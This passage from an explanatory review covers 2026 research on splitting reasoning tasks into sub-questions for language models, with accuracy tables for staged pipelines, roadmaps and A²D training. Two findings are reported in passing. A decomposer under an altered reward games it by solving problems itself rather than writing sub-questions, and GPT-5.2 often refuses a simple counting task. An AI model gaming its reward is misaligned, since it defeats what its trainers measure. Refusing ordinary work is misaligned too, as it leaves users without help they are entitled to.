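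With the full list, the method used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 1.3 times for "Are you sure?" and 6.5 times for self-consistency. It also needs a good list for each question. People had checked the lists used in the main tests. Working alone, Qwen2.5 72B wrote valid lists for 103 of 120 questions.

### Newer models and lost information

GPT-5.1 lost the most accuracy when it answered sub-questions in calls that did not include the original question. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of leaving out the original in 21 open models, including some released after GPT-5.1. Their programs split a mathematics problem into stages, such as listing the quantities and then writing the expressions to compute. In one version, each stage received only the previous stage's output, and in the other it also received the original problem.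 The table shows the percentage of 200 competition problems that each model solved.

| Model | One call | Stages without the problem | Stages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 15.0 | 55.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.5 | 45.0 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 55.5 | 78.0 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 71.0 | 55.5 | 65.5 |

Hiding the problem lowered the score of Gemma 4 12B, one of the newest models in the test, by 37 points. Restoring it recovered most of the loss, but all four models still did best with a single call.

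Much of the loss came from the wording of one instruction, which asked a stage to list the numerical quantities. The stage then dropped the relationships between them. In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues added a request to keep "every relationship stated between them", and the loss from hiding the problem fell from 36.5 points to 7 for Gemma 3 12B. Showing the problem again worked best right after the stage that lost information, and showing it only before that stage was worse than not showing it again at all.

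Least-to-most prompting avoids much of this problem because the program passes every earlier answer to the model and asks the original question last.

Splitting a task can also let a cheap model replace an expensive one, if the task divides cleanly into very small steps. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) reports tests of such steps, including choosing an operation and extracting its arguments, with models ranging from half a billion parameters to Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable. Scores on four of the five tasks were nearly flat across that range. On the fifth, naming a shape from its description, scores rose with model strength, from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for Opus and Fable. Each task had about 20 cases or fewer, so small differences mean little.

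### Where explicit sub-questions still help

A list can still help with problems that a model cannot solve alone, provided that the list is right. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, gave models a roadmap of intermediate goals for hard mathematics problems. On 38 AIME problems that Qwen3 8B had failed in an earlier screening, they gave the model eight new attempts under each of several conditions:

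| Help in the prompt | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| A general instruction to split the problem | 5 |
| A roadmap for a different problem | 5 |
| The right roadmap | 17 |

Telling the model to decompose the problem helped no more than giving it an irrelevant roadmap. Knowing the parts of the specific problem did help. However, GPT-5.4 wrote the roadmaps with access to the reference solution, so much of the work of solving the problem was already done. Zhou and colleagues' handwritten lists for GSM8K had the same limitation.

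On a separate set of 354 problems, six models with 8 to 671 billion parameters could solve every tested step in isolation but still failed the whole problem in 33–48% of cases, even when given the correct roadmap and the answers to its steps. Removing likely grading errors reduced this to 24–37%. Wang and colleagues had selected problems where a small model showed this kind of gap, so the figures do not describe mathematics problems in general.

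Sub-questions can also help during training, so that the finished model works without them. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called A²D, which trains two models from the same starting point:

1. **Train a decomposer.** One model writes sub-questions and earns a reward if a second model, given those sub-questions, solves the problem in at least one of several attempts.
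2. **Add hints to the training problems.** The decomposer writes sub-questions for every problem.
3. **Train a reasoner.** The other model first tries each problem without hints. If it usually fails, it tries again with the sub-questions.
4. **Remove the hints.** The reasoner learns to produce the successful solutions from the problem alone.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics tests, taken without hints.

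| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | A²D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.9 | 23.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 23.8 | 25.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

A²D beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 3 points on Qwen2.5 7B and by about 1 point on the other models. When Chen, Qin and colleagues kept the hints in the prompt throughout training and testing, the model did better for the first 100 training steps and then fell behind. They think it came to rely on the hints and explored less on its own.

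With the full reward, the decomposer wrote roughly two broad sub-questions per problem, such as how to set up equations from the given conditions. With a different reward and no check on the format, it stopped writing sub-questions and solved the problem itself. All the models were small, so the gains may not carry over to frontier models.

Stronger models can still skip an easy decomposition. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether a string of up to 101 zeros and ones contained more ones than zeros. It was almost always right with its hidden reasoning on, but its accuracy fell to chance on longer strings with the reasoning off. Telling it to count the ones step by step helped little. It often refused or gave a wrong total without working through the string.

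On the other two tasks, finding three numbers that satisfy a condition and finding a path through a network, GPT-5.2 did not skip steps, and "think step by step" was enough for it to choose a sensible method. A limit of 50 or 100 words lowered its accuracy on long inputs. Tomlinson and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified mathematical model of how language models work, the number of written steps for all three tasks must grow at least in proportion to the input.

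Explicit guidance may help on tasks where a model might take a shortcut, but the counting test shows that an instruction may not be enough. A program can enforce the steps by making each one a separate call, as in the million-step run.
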